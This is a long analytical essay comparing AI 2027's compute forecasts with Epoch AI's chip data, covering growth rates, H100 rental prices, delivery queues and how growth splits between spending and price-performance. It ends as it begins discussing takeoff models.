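Dean's AI 2027 forecast and Epoch AI count slightly different sets of chips. The forecast leaves out any accelerator with a total processing performance below 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's 15,800, while Epoch AI has no such minimum. The forecast therefore excludes Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's first Trainium, each with 0.15 to 0.20 H100e of computing power.

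The chips that Dean's definition excludes provided about 0.8 million of the 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024. Without them the stock was about 6.1 million, so his figure of 8.5 million was 40% too high, rather than 23%. The exclusion matters less as stronger chips replace weaker ones. It lowers the 2025 total from about 20 million to about 19 million, which is still above his forecast.

Counting B300s at 4 bits instead of 8 would have the opposite effect, adding about 1.2 million H100e for those sold through October 2025. Dean's forecast doesn't seem to include such a gain, because he compared Nvidia's chips at 16 bits and rated the B200 at 2.5 times an H100, the same ratio Epoch AI uses for chips in racks. Epoch AI's count is therefore close to what he was trying to predict, and switching to 4 bits would only make his forecast look lower.

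The choice of precision will matter more for 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on Epoch AI's data, puts Blackwell chips at half of the world's 8-bit computing power in mid-2026. If B300s made up two thirds of the Blackwell computing power sold since October 2025, counting them at 4 bits would add 4 million to 5 million H100e to the mid-2026 stock.

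### Why the reported growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, and they appear to conflict until one checks what each measures.

| Annual factor | Quantity | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Stock | Nvidia only | Since 2019 |
| 3.3x | Quarterly additions | All five tracked designers, three of them only from 2024 | 2022 to 2025 |
| About 6x | Quarterly additions | Nvidia and Google | 2023 |
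| 2.5x | Quarterly additions | All five | Since 2024 |
| 2.6x | Stock | All five | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

The 2.3x figure is the lowest because it averages the boom with the slower years before it. Epoch AI calculated it when the Hopper generation still made up 77% of Nvidia's installed computing power, so it also leaves out most of the Blackwell chips. Nvidia's additions alone grew about 4x in 2023 and 3x in 2024.

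Epoch AI calculated the 3.3x annual growth factor (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x) from quarterly sales, although it is often quoted as the growth of the total stock and Epoch AI introduces it that way. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computing power sold in each quarter. The annual factor is *e* to the power *b*, where *b* is the line's slope per year.

A straight-line fit assumes a constant growth rate, but growth varied over these years. Additions rose slowly in 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 91,000 in the fourth. In the last quarter of 2023 they reached 534,000, 5.9 times as many as a year earlier. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), treat the years since 2024 separately and find growth of 2.5x a year, which is below the earlier estimate's entire interval. That interval measures only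 how precisely one line fits the data, so it doesn't show whether growth will continue at that rate.

The data omit some designers before 2024, which adds a smaller distortion. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, additions grew 3.4x a year with all designers included and 3.2x with only Nvidia and Google, so the change in coverage explains little of the gap between 3.3x and 2.5x.

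Forecasts of additions made in 2024 or later are best compared with growth of 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026. Dean's table implies slightly slower growth in additions, at 2.2x to 2.4x a year from 2025 to 2027.

### Whether growth has slowed further

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in additions has slowed again since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, because the quarterly figures vary so much that steady growth could have produced the same pattern. At a steady 2.5x a year, additions would rise 26% every quarter. They rose 40% in the last quarter of 2024, then 43%, 12% and 28% in the next three. The slowest of those rates is equivalent to 1.6x a year and the fastest to 4.2x.

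New chip generations cause much of this variation. Additions jumped when Blackwell replaced Hopper. Epoch AI suggests that the recent weakness may be a lull before the next jump, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. It recorded nearly $20 billion in Rubin sales over the following three months. If additions don't speed up once the data include those sales, the evidence for a real slowdown will be stronger.

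The stock's growth fell from 3x in 2025 to 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. It would have fallen towards 2.5x even if additions had kept growing at 2.5x a year, so the fall is not separate evidence that growth in additions slowed.

Growth in capacity for running AI agents is more likely to slow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that this capacity grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026. But according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much of it as those sold a year earlier. Blackwell's GB300 has eight times the capacity of Hopper's H200 in Epoch AI's model, while a Rubin chip should have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Extending the 4.6x rate would assume another improvement as large as the one from Hopper to Blackwell.

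### The stock at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 12.6 million H100e in mid-2025, or about 12.2 million after its later correction for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Growth of 2.6x over the following year brings the stock to 32 or 33 million in mid-2026. Reaching the 40 million that Dean forecast for the end of 2026 would then require another 7 or 8 million in six months, less than the more than 12 million the industry added in the first half of the year.

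Sales since July suggest that the stock passed 40 million around October. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, probably including about $88 billion from computing products. At Epoch AI's price for the B300, about $17,000 per H100e, that buys roughly 5 million H100e. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100e in the third quarter, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also added chips. The estimate for Nvidia is too high if rising memory costs have pushed up its prices, and too low if Rubin provides more computing power per dollar than the B300.

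If additions in the second half of 2026 only match those in the first, the stock will end the year at about 45 million H100e. If additions are 2.5 times those of the second half of 2025, it will reach about 52 million. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow 2x to 3x over the year, from 20 million to between 40 and 60 million. Dean's forecast is at the bottom of that range and is probably 10% to 25% too low.

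These totals may still change. Epoch AI updated its sales database on November 24, 2026, and earlier updates have changed the figures for past quarters as well as adding new quarters. But only a downward revision of more than a tenth would bring the projected stock to 40 million.

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 now requires less growth in that year than he expected. The stock would have to grow 1.9x to 2.2x, from between 45 and 52 million at the end of 2026, compared with 2.5x in his table. Additions would have to rise to about 50 million, from between 25 and 32 million in 2026. The 75% revenue growth that Nvidia forecasts for almost the same period would be roughly enough if higher prices don't account for too much of it and other designers keep pace.

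## What rental prices and waiting times say about supply and demand

Most forecasts of Nvidia's sales were too low, and so was AI 2027's forecast of the world's stock of accelerators for 2025. Rental prices help show how badly buyers wanted chips and whether they would have taken more, which a count of chips alone doesn't show. Many AI developers rent accelerators by the hour, either from hyperscalers or from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that specialize in renting out GPUs.

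### The price test and what spoils it

If the quantity of computing power and its price both rise, demand has grown faster than supply. If the quantity rises and the price falls, supply has grown faster. Let *q* be the factor by which the quantity grows in a year and *p* the factor by which the price changes. Demand at an unchanged price has then grown by

*d* = *q* × *p*<sup>*ε*</sup>

where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which buyers reduce their use when the price rises by 1%. A falling price (*p* below 1) means that demand grew more slowly than supply, but demand may still have doubled. The relevant quantity is the whole stock, because renters can choose between old and new chips.

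Old chips lose value when better ones arrive, even if there is no glut. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year for Nvidia's leading chips. If rents follow the cost of new computing power, H100 rents should fall by 29% to 33% a year while supply and demand stay in balance. A smaller fall is a sign of strong demand, and depreciation can't cause a rise.

Prices in long contracts are a poor guide to current prices. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported that customers paid about $40 million a year per megawatt of AI data center on contracts of three to six months, and between a quarter and just under half as much on contracts of five years or more. Some of the difference is a discount for commitment, but a five-year price also reflects the market when the customer signed.

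Quoted prices can be far from what customers pay. *Spotlight* (2026) found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged an average of $10.08 an hour for an H100 on demand in June 2026, but $2.87 for spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, compared with $2.74 on an index of completed neocloud rentals.

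List prices also react late. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers usually fix an on-demand price for months and let the share of their chips that is rented vary. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025. One-year contract prices, however, had hardly moved that spring.

Finally, Nvidia may ration its chips by waiting list instead of raising prices. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said in November 2026 that rents for Nvidia's B300 had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction, but the company's gross margin slipped from 75% to 74.8%, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia attributed the dip to the early stages of the Rubin rollout, so the dip doesn't prove that the company deliberately kept its prices low. But Nvidia evidently did not charge as much as the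 shortage would have allowed. When a seller charges less than buyers would pay, a queue forms, so delivery times need to be considered alongside prices.

### H100 rents and delivery times since 2023

The best single series is the price of a one-year H100 contract, which SemiAnalysis collects by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. The table gives the middle half of the prices, in dollars per GPU-hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

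Most of the short-term prices come from the same page, but those for May 2023 come from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), those for August 2026 come from the data company Silicon Data, as reported in 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, and those for October 2026 come from the index of completed rentals. These sources measure slightly different things, so small differences between their prices mean little.

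| Period | One-year contract | Short-term rental | Delivery or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 | $4.76 to $6.33 (May) | No comparable figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65 to $3.30 | No comparable figure | 8 to 12 months |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50 to $3.10 | No comparable figure | 3 to 4 months |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20 to $2.50 | $3.90 | 2 to 3 months |
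| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90 to $2.10 | $2.85 to $3.15 | No comparable figure |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80 to $2.10 | $2.50 to $3.00 | No comparable figure |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $2.20 to $3.00 | No comparable figure |
| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $2.20 to $3.00 | Spare capacity running out |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | Sold out | New Blackwell systems in June or July |
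| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | Sold out | No comparable figure |
| August 2026 | No comparable figure | Nearly $3 | Top chips sold out through 2026 (July) |
| October 2026 | No comparable figure | $2.74 | No comparable figure |

### The queue of 2023

Waiting times point to a severe shortage in 2023. The research firm Omdia put the wait for H100 servers at 36 to 52 weeks late that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Buyers faced this wait even though Nvidia, by Epoch AI's estimate, shipped more than three times as many H100s in the second half of the year as in the first. One-year contracts cost about $3 an hour throughout 2023, so prices alone would suggest that supply and demand were nearly in balance.

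Demand almost certainly grew faster than supply in 2023. Duplicate orders may have lengthened the queue, but Nvidia's sales the following year suggest that most of the demand was real.

### Falling rents in 2024 and the case for a glut

By February 2024, the wait for Nvidia's AI GPUs had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to a note from the bank UBS described in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. UBS thought this might mean that Nvidia's growth was about to peak, but it still raised its earnings forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* reports that the wait was down to 8–12 weeks by spring.

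A wait is roughly the number of chips on order divided by monthly deliveries, so it can shrink because deliveries rise or because orders fall. Epoch AI estimates that H100 and H200 shipments rose from 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023 to 551,000 in the first quarter of 2024. With the same number of chips on order, that increase would have cut a ten-month wait to just under eight months. The rest of the fall in waiting times must have come from fewer outstanding orders or from suppliers expecting much larger deliveries soon. TechSpot described the same two possibilities at the time and cited the view that both were likely.

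There was also direct evidence of spare chips. *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (TrendForce, 2024) reports that some large buyers of H100s were reselling them. TechPowerUp explained that for some of them, renting from the big cloud providers had become cheaper than running their own chips, and that others had reduced their orders.

Supply very probably grew faster than demand in 2024. The midpoint price of one-year H100 rental contracts fell from $2.80 an hour in the first quarter to $2.00 in the fourth, a rate of about 36% a year. That is slightly faster than depreciation would explain, and Blackwell, the chip that would make the H100 obsolete, only began shipping at the end of the period.

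The end of panic buying, which had kept rental prices far above the cost of providing the service, explains the resales and lower rents better than a glut of chips does. In a glut, companies that can rent cheaply or buy secondhand should eventually stop ordering new chips, but Nvidia's sales kept growing.

### 2025: slower depreciation than expected

Between the last quarter of 2024 and October 2025, the one-year price fell another 15%, to $1.70. Carmen Li, who founded Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell that year for every chip and that people expected them to "keep going down forever". SemiAnalysis also says that people generally expected Blackwell's lower cost of computing to push H100 rents down considerably.

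Depreciation alone would have cut rents by about twice the 15% they fell in 2025, so demand at least kept pace with a stock that nearly tripled. Demand was probably ahead by the autumn, when rents stopped falling. By the simple test, which ignores depreciation, supply grew slightly faster than demand. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned in November that a lack of computing power was holding back growth. The evidence supports only moderate confidence that demand kept pace, because the expected rate of depreciation comes from comparing two chips and there are no good data on delivery times for the year.

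### Old chips become more expensive in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 41% from October 2025 to April 2026, to $2.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis found that by March, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. Some tenants were dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

Rental prices rose in 2026 even for older chips. The A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January, according to data from the price tracker Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. H100 rents rose 35% over the same period. Early in the year, SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. By November, some Hopper contracts were being renewed at up to twice the original rate, according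 to Kress.

Prices did not rise for every old chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the median posted price of three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for still older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of these changes may come from providers adding and removing listings, but the pattern is plausible because the oldest chips have too little memory for many current models, which makes them poor substitutes when H100s are unavailable.

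The indices agree much more on the direction of the market than on the size or timing of the rise. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports that its sources in China called SemiAnalysis's 40% too high and put the increase there at 20% to 30%. In Ornn's data, as described in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), most rents fell in the first quarter and H100 rents began to rise only in May, months after contract prices had. The gaps are largest for Blackwell. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz gives Ornn's price for a B200 in early March as $2.31, less than half of Silicon Data's figure for January.

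Higher costs were partly responsible for the rise in rents. When memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. This held back supply just as demand was rising. But the world's computing power still grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which would normally have lowered rents a lot. Only much faster growth in demand can explain why they rose.

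By September, some buyers could not get chips even when they offered more than the market price. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-GPU server on a three-month rental, 15% above the top of the regional price range, and found no supply. The neocloud Nebius announced that it would raise its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

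Demand therefore grew faster than supply from late 2025 until at least October 2026. The evidence for this is stronger than for any other period since 2023, because rents rose for chips that should have been losing value.

### The price cuts of November 2026

Supply may since have overtaken demand. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX, which rents out computing power from its own data centers, cut its Blackwell prices by up to 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in Waters's *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026). Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reports that Anthropic might not renew a deal for H200s.

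A 35% cut would roughly cancel the 60% rise that Kress had described for the B300. The cut also comes from only one seller. Unsold servers may reflect weak credit as much as weak demand, because many neoclouds borrow to buy chips and can't buy them without a loan, even if they have customers waiting. Waters notes that CoreWeave's bonds were yielding about 18%.

That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that supply still lagged behind current demand but warned that several chipmakers were counting on orders from the same few buyers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. Supply may have overtaken demand for rented Blackwell chips in November, but confidence in this is low because the evidence is only a few weeks of price cuts.

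### Why forecasts were low and why there were not more chips

The table shows demand growth in the three most recent periods, calculated with the formula. The calculation uses the one-year H100 price as the price of all computing power and adjusts the 2024 growth in the stock for chips missing from Epoch AI's records. Nobody has measured the elasticity well, so the table shows results for three values.

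| Period | Growth in the stock | Change in rent | Growth in demand, *ε* = 0.5 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.4x | −33% | 2.8x | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| 2025 | 2.9x | −14% | 2.7x | 2.5x | 2.2x |
| Year to mid-2026 | 2.6x | +23% | 2.9x | 3.2x | 3.9x |

Rents fell by a third in 2024, but demand still grew by at least half under all three assumptions. With an elasticity of 1, demand grew as much as spending did, 2.3-fold, far more than the 26% growth Gartner had forecast for AI chip sales that year. Demand could therefore far exceed a forecast even in a year when supply grew faster than demand.

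Unexpected demand explains the forecast error, which is the difference between what the industry sold and what forecasters expected, while limited supply explains the shortage, which is the difference between what buyers wanted at current prices and what the industry sold. In August 2026, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 45% in the next fiscal year. Nvidia said that its suppliers could support growth of about 70% and that its customers' plans implied 100%. If Nvidia is right, the forecast is about 25 percentage points too low because analysts underestimated demand, and the shortage is about another 30 points because memory is scarce.

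Limited supply can't explain why a forecast was too low, because it lowers actual growth and brings it closer to the forecast. With unlimited memory, Nvidia might grow by the full 100%, and the analysts' error would be 55 points instead of 25. Supply limits better explain forecasts that were too high, possibly including those for Google's TPUs in 2026.

During a shortage, companies already sell every chip they can make, so extra orders only lengthen the queue until suppliers expand production. The 2023 forecasts proved too low because TSMC and the memory makers expanded so quickly once the orders arrived. Forecasters underestimated how many chips buyers would want, and many also underestimated how much more the factories could produce within a year or two.

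## How much growth came from spending and how much from better chips

Unexpected demand made most forecasts too low, but the world can gain computing power in two ways. Buyers can spend more money, or each dollar can buy more computing power. Let *A* be the computing power added in a year, *E* the money spent on accelerators and *v* the computing power per dollar. Then

*A* = *E* × *v*

The annual factors multiply in the same way. If spending doubles and price-performance rises 1.5x, additions triple. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the growth:

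spending's share = ln(growth factor of *E*) / ln(growth factor of *A*)

In this example, spending accounts for 63% of the growth and better chips for 37%.

### The split in 2024 and 2025

Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing products rose 2.6x, from $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show the computing power of Nvidia's chips rising 3.0x, from 1.10 million H100e in calendar 2023 to 3.32 million in 2024. Each dollar bought about 1.15 times as much computing power, and spending accounts for 87% of the growth. The fiscal and calendar years are a month apart, but aligning them changes spending's share by about two percentage points.

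The other rows of the table use Epoch AI's estimates of spending and price-performance for each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimates use 8-bit performance for every chip.

| Chips and period | Additions | Spending | Computing power per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2023 to 2024 | 3.0x | 2.6x | 1.15x | 87% |
| Nvidia, 2024 to 2025 | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1.7x | 47% |
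| All designers covered, 2023 to 2024 | 3.8x | 3.1x | 1.2x | 85% |
| Nvidia and Google only, 2023 to 2024 | 3.1x | 2.7x | 1.1x | 89% |
| All designers covered, 2024 to 2025 | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1.7x | 49% |

Spending on accelerators rose from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in additions. The 2024 increase is somewhat overstated because the 2023 data leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Counting only Nvidia and Google removes that distortion and hardly changes the split between spending and better chips.

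The 2024 estimate for Nvidia is sensitive to the assumed chip price, because an error in that price changes the estimated price-performance but not the spending. If an H100 cost $27,000 in 2023, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and the later prices are right, additions grew only about 2.7x in 2024, and nearly all of that growth came from spending.

The 2025 gain in computing power per dollar is too large to come from any plausible error in the estimated chip prices. A B200 would have to cost about $71,000, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate, for Blackwell chips to offer no more computing power per dollar than the H100 did in 2024.

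The totals also mix two kinds of price. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. Google's TPU v6e made up 5% of spending in 2025 but 15% of the computing power. A shift of orders from Nvidia to Google therefore raises measured price-performance even if neither company's chips improve. The effect on the split was small in 2025, since leaving out the v6e and Trainium2 raises spending's share only from 49% to 50%. It may grow in 2026, when Epoch AI plans to include the higher prices that outside customers such as Anthropic pay for TPUs, which will lower measured price-performance even if the chips stay the same.

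These shares do not explain what caused the growth, because better chips can themselves lead buyers to spend more. When computing power per dollar rises by a factor *v*, spending changes by a factor of *v*<sup>*ε*−1</sup>, where *ε* is again the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the 1.7x improvement of 2025 would by itself have raised spending 1.7x, slightly more than the actual increase. Because the elasticity is uncertain, we can't infer from the 49% how much the stock would have grown without Blackwell.

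### A rough split for 2026

No complete estimate of chip spending exists yet for 2026, but Nvidia's data-center revenue gives an approximation. It was about $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 2.2 times the $41 billion of a year earlier. The world added 12 to 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, about 2.2 to 2.3 times as many as in the first half of 2025. Spending therefore accounts for roughly nine tenths or more of the growth, although Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and leaves out its competitors' sales.

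Such a high share for spending is plausible because there was no new generation of chips to buy. Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales before August, and the B300 that replaced the B200 is no faster at 8 bits. Some of the extra spending may also have gone toward higher prices, since analysts expected TSMC to be able to package only about 1.6 times as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025, well below the growth in Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia charged more per chip than Epoch AI assumes, the estimated additions are too high and spending's share is even higher.

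### Jumps between generations and the long-run trend

Price-performance improves mainly when buyers move to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI finds that it rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The average from 2023 to 2025 was 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

The H100's price explains the slow start. The H100, which was replacing the A100 in 2023, is more than three times as fast but cost about two and a half times as much. In early 2023 a dollar spent on H100s bought only 27% more computing power than a dollar spent on A100s, and Nvidia kept most of the value of the improvement as revenue. The change to Blackwell was much better for buyers. In late 2024 a dollar spent on GB200s, the version of the B200 sold in racks, bought 1.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s.

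Over two generations, the gain is much closer to the long-run trend. The GB200 offered 2.7 times the A100's computing power per dollar and arrived about four and a half years later, which is 1.25x a year. The 470 GPUs that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied improved 1.33x a year on the same measure. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a similar 36% a year for 16-bit speed, but per chip, not per dollar. The 49% is probably too high to extend for several years, because the period it covers begins just before one large jump and ends just after it.

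Rubin may now bring another rise in price-performance. Blackwell made up 20% of all chip spending in its first quarter, and average price-performance rose by a quarter in those three months. Rubin provided just under 19% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its own first quarter. If its price per H100e is much lower than Blackwell's, better chips will account for more of the growth in 2027 than in 2026, though expensive memory makes that less certain.

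### How 4-bit counting shifts the credit

Epoch AI's 49% figure also depends on the number format, because Epoch apparently rates the GB300, the rack version of the B300, at 4 bits. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys 32% more computing power than a dollar spent on a GB200 at 4 bits, but about 12% less at 8 bits, because the GB300 costs more and is no faster in that format.

Counting the GB300 at 8 bits lowers the average improvement from 49% to about 40% a year, with almost no improvement between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The next table shows how this choice affects the 2025 split between spending and better chips. Spending grew 1.6x that year however the GB300 is counted.

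| How chips are compared | Growth in additions, 2024 to 2025 | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.7x | 49% |
| Total processing performance | 3.1x | 43% |
| Blackwell's 4-bit operations against older chips' 8-bit operations | 4.7x | 32% |

The last row overstates the gain because it mixes number formats. Measures that include memory also attribute more of the growth to better chips. Epoch AI's inference index measures capacity for running AI agents, which was added 3.3 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Spending was 2.2 times as high, which accounts for about 65% of the growth on this measure, compared with 90% or more when capacity is measured at 8 bits.

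### Counting silicon instead of dollars

Spending is a poor measure of how many chips factories produced, because most of a B200's price goes to Nvidia's profit, research and other costs rather than manufacturing. If Nvidia raised its margin, spending could grow without any increase in the number of chips sold.

However, Nvidia's gross margin has hardly changed since the boom began to level out. NVIDIA (2025) reported 74.6% for the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% a year later, and Tom's Hardware reported 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 quarters, Nvidia's revenue grew 2.03x and its production costs grew 1.93x. Changes in the margin therefore explain little of the growth, though they don't show how much of the production cost was due to rising memory prices.

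AI 2027 splits growth into die area and computing power per square millimeter, which avoids using prices. Nvidia's dies have stayed close to the same size, so counting dies gives almost the same result as measuring their area. By Epoch AI's estimates, all the growth in the computing power Nvidia shipped between 2023 and 2024 came from higher production. Nvidia shipped 3.1 times as many dies, while the average computing power per die fell 3% because so many of them went into the slow H20.

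In the first three quarters of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.0 times as many dies as a year earlier, each with 1.4 times the computing power. By this measure, the increase in dies accounts for 67% of the growth, whereas spending accounts for 47% in the year as a whole. The shares differ because the price per die fell. A B200 has two dies and costs $37,000, or $18,500 per die, about a third less than the $28,000 price of a single-die H100 in 2024. The dollar split counts this price cut as part of the growth from better chips.

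The number of wafers used for AI chips, like the number of dies, grew faster than spending in 2025. Alderson's rough counts in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* are 117,000 wafers in 2023, 370,000 in 2024 and an estimated 670,000 in 2025, which is growth of 3.2x and then 1.8x.

### Dividing the forecast errors

A forecast of growth in computing power can be wrong about spending, price-performance or both. The ratio of actual to forecast growth is the ratio for spending multiplied by the ratio for price-performance, so taking logarithms splits the error into a part from each, just as it splits the growth itself.

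After 2025, Cotra's path has spending growing 1.41x a year and computing power per dollar 1.32x, or 1.87x together. Additions to the world's stock have grown faster, by about 2.5x a year since 2024. Computing power per dollar has improved 1.40x a year at 8-bit precision, which implies that spending grew about 1.8x a year. On these figures, spending accounts for about 80% of the gap between Cotra's path and actual growth, and computing power per dollar for the other 20%. If computing power per dollar instead improved 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, spending's share falls to about 60%. Under both measures, Cotra underestimated growth in spending more than growth in computing power per dollar. The comparison again assumes that the largest training run and the world's additions grow at the same rate.

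AI 2027 published a total cost of ownership for each H100e, which makes its forecast easier to test. The last column below is Epoch AI's estimate of chip spending divided by the computing power added, so it leaves out servers, networking and buildings.

| Year | AI 2027, full cost per H100e | Epoch AI, chips only |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50,000 | $29,000 |
| 2024 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| 2025 | $25,000 | $14,000 |

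The forecast cost is about 1.7 times the chip cost in all three years, which is a plausible allowance for everything else a data center needs. The steady ratio also means that Dean closely predicted the fall in prices during 2025. He expected computing power per dollar to grow 1.6x, and it grew 1.7x.

Dean expected additions to grow 2.2x in 2025. At his unit costs, that implies spending would grow 1.4x, but it actually grew 1.6x, and this gap accounts for nearly four fifths of his error. His table also lists total spending on AI data centers, which grows 1.5x. With that figure, spending accounts for a little under half of his error. If growth is instead split between the amount of silicon produced and chip efficiency, nearly all of his error was in production.

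### Hyperscaler capital spending as a check

Regulatory filings show that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This figure provides a check that does not rely on estimated chip prices, but it counts only cash payments, so it leaves out most equipment obtained through finance leases.

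| Year | World spending on accelerators | Hyperscaler capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | About $150 billion, at 70% growth a year |
| 2024 | $120 billion | $226 billion, without Oracle |
| 2025 | $196 billion | About $440 billion |
| 2026 | No full-year estimate | $690 billion to $730 billion (forecast) |

The 2024 figure comes from AI 2027, and the 2025 figure follows from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025).

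Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 2.9x from 2023 to 2025, while spending on accelerators grew 5.0x. Hyperscalers also buy land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and in 2024 they moved much of their budgets towards AI. Using capital spending as *E* in the identity would attribute a 3.6x gain over the two years to better chips, instead of 2.1x.

AI servers took about 44% of the four companies' capital spending in 2024, according to the figures in AI 2027. Accelerators alone took a smaller share, about a quarter of the five hyperscalers' $440 billion in capital spending in 2025. The hyperscalers spent about $90 billion on a little under 60% of Nvidia's output, and perhaps another $20 billion on TPUs, Trainiums and AMD chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog assigns 75% of 2026 capital spending to AI infrastructure, but this includes chips, data centers and other equipment.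 Treating all of it as chip spending would roughly triple a forecast of accelerator sales.

Forecasts of these budgets have been as unreliable as forecasts of chip sales. Dean based his estimates for 2025 on four of the companies' announced plans, which totaled $320 billion. Oracle, the fifth company, bought the fewest Nvidia chips, so its spending can explain only part of the gap between that total and $440 billion. For 2026, the analysts' consensus rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. FactSet (2026) gives more than $690 billion for the companies' fiscal years. The 50% rise in the consensus over six months is larger than the error in AI 2027's forecast of additions for 2025.

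The five hyperscalers' budget forecasts for 2026 imply that their spending would grow 60% to 70%. Their purchases from Nvidia's data-center business grew by a similar amount, 71%, in the year to October. But that business grew 110% overall, because other buyers increased their purchases much faster. The hyperscalers' budgets were therefore a good guide to their own chip purchases in 2026, but not to the world's.

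## What the record means for the hardware inputs of takeoff models

Forecasters have predicted fairly well how fast chips would improve but have underestimated how many chips companies would make and buy. Takeoff models use both as inputs, so an error in either one changes the dates they produce.

### How chips enter the models

The supply of chips limits training runs, experiments, and how many trained AIs can work at the same time. The number of AIs matters more once they do research themselves, because each copy is then an extra researcher.

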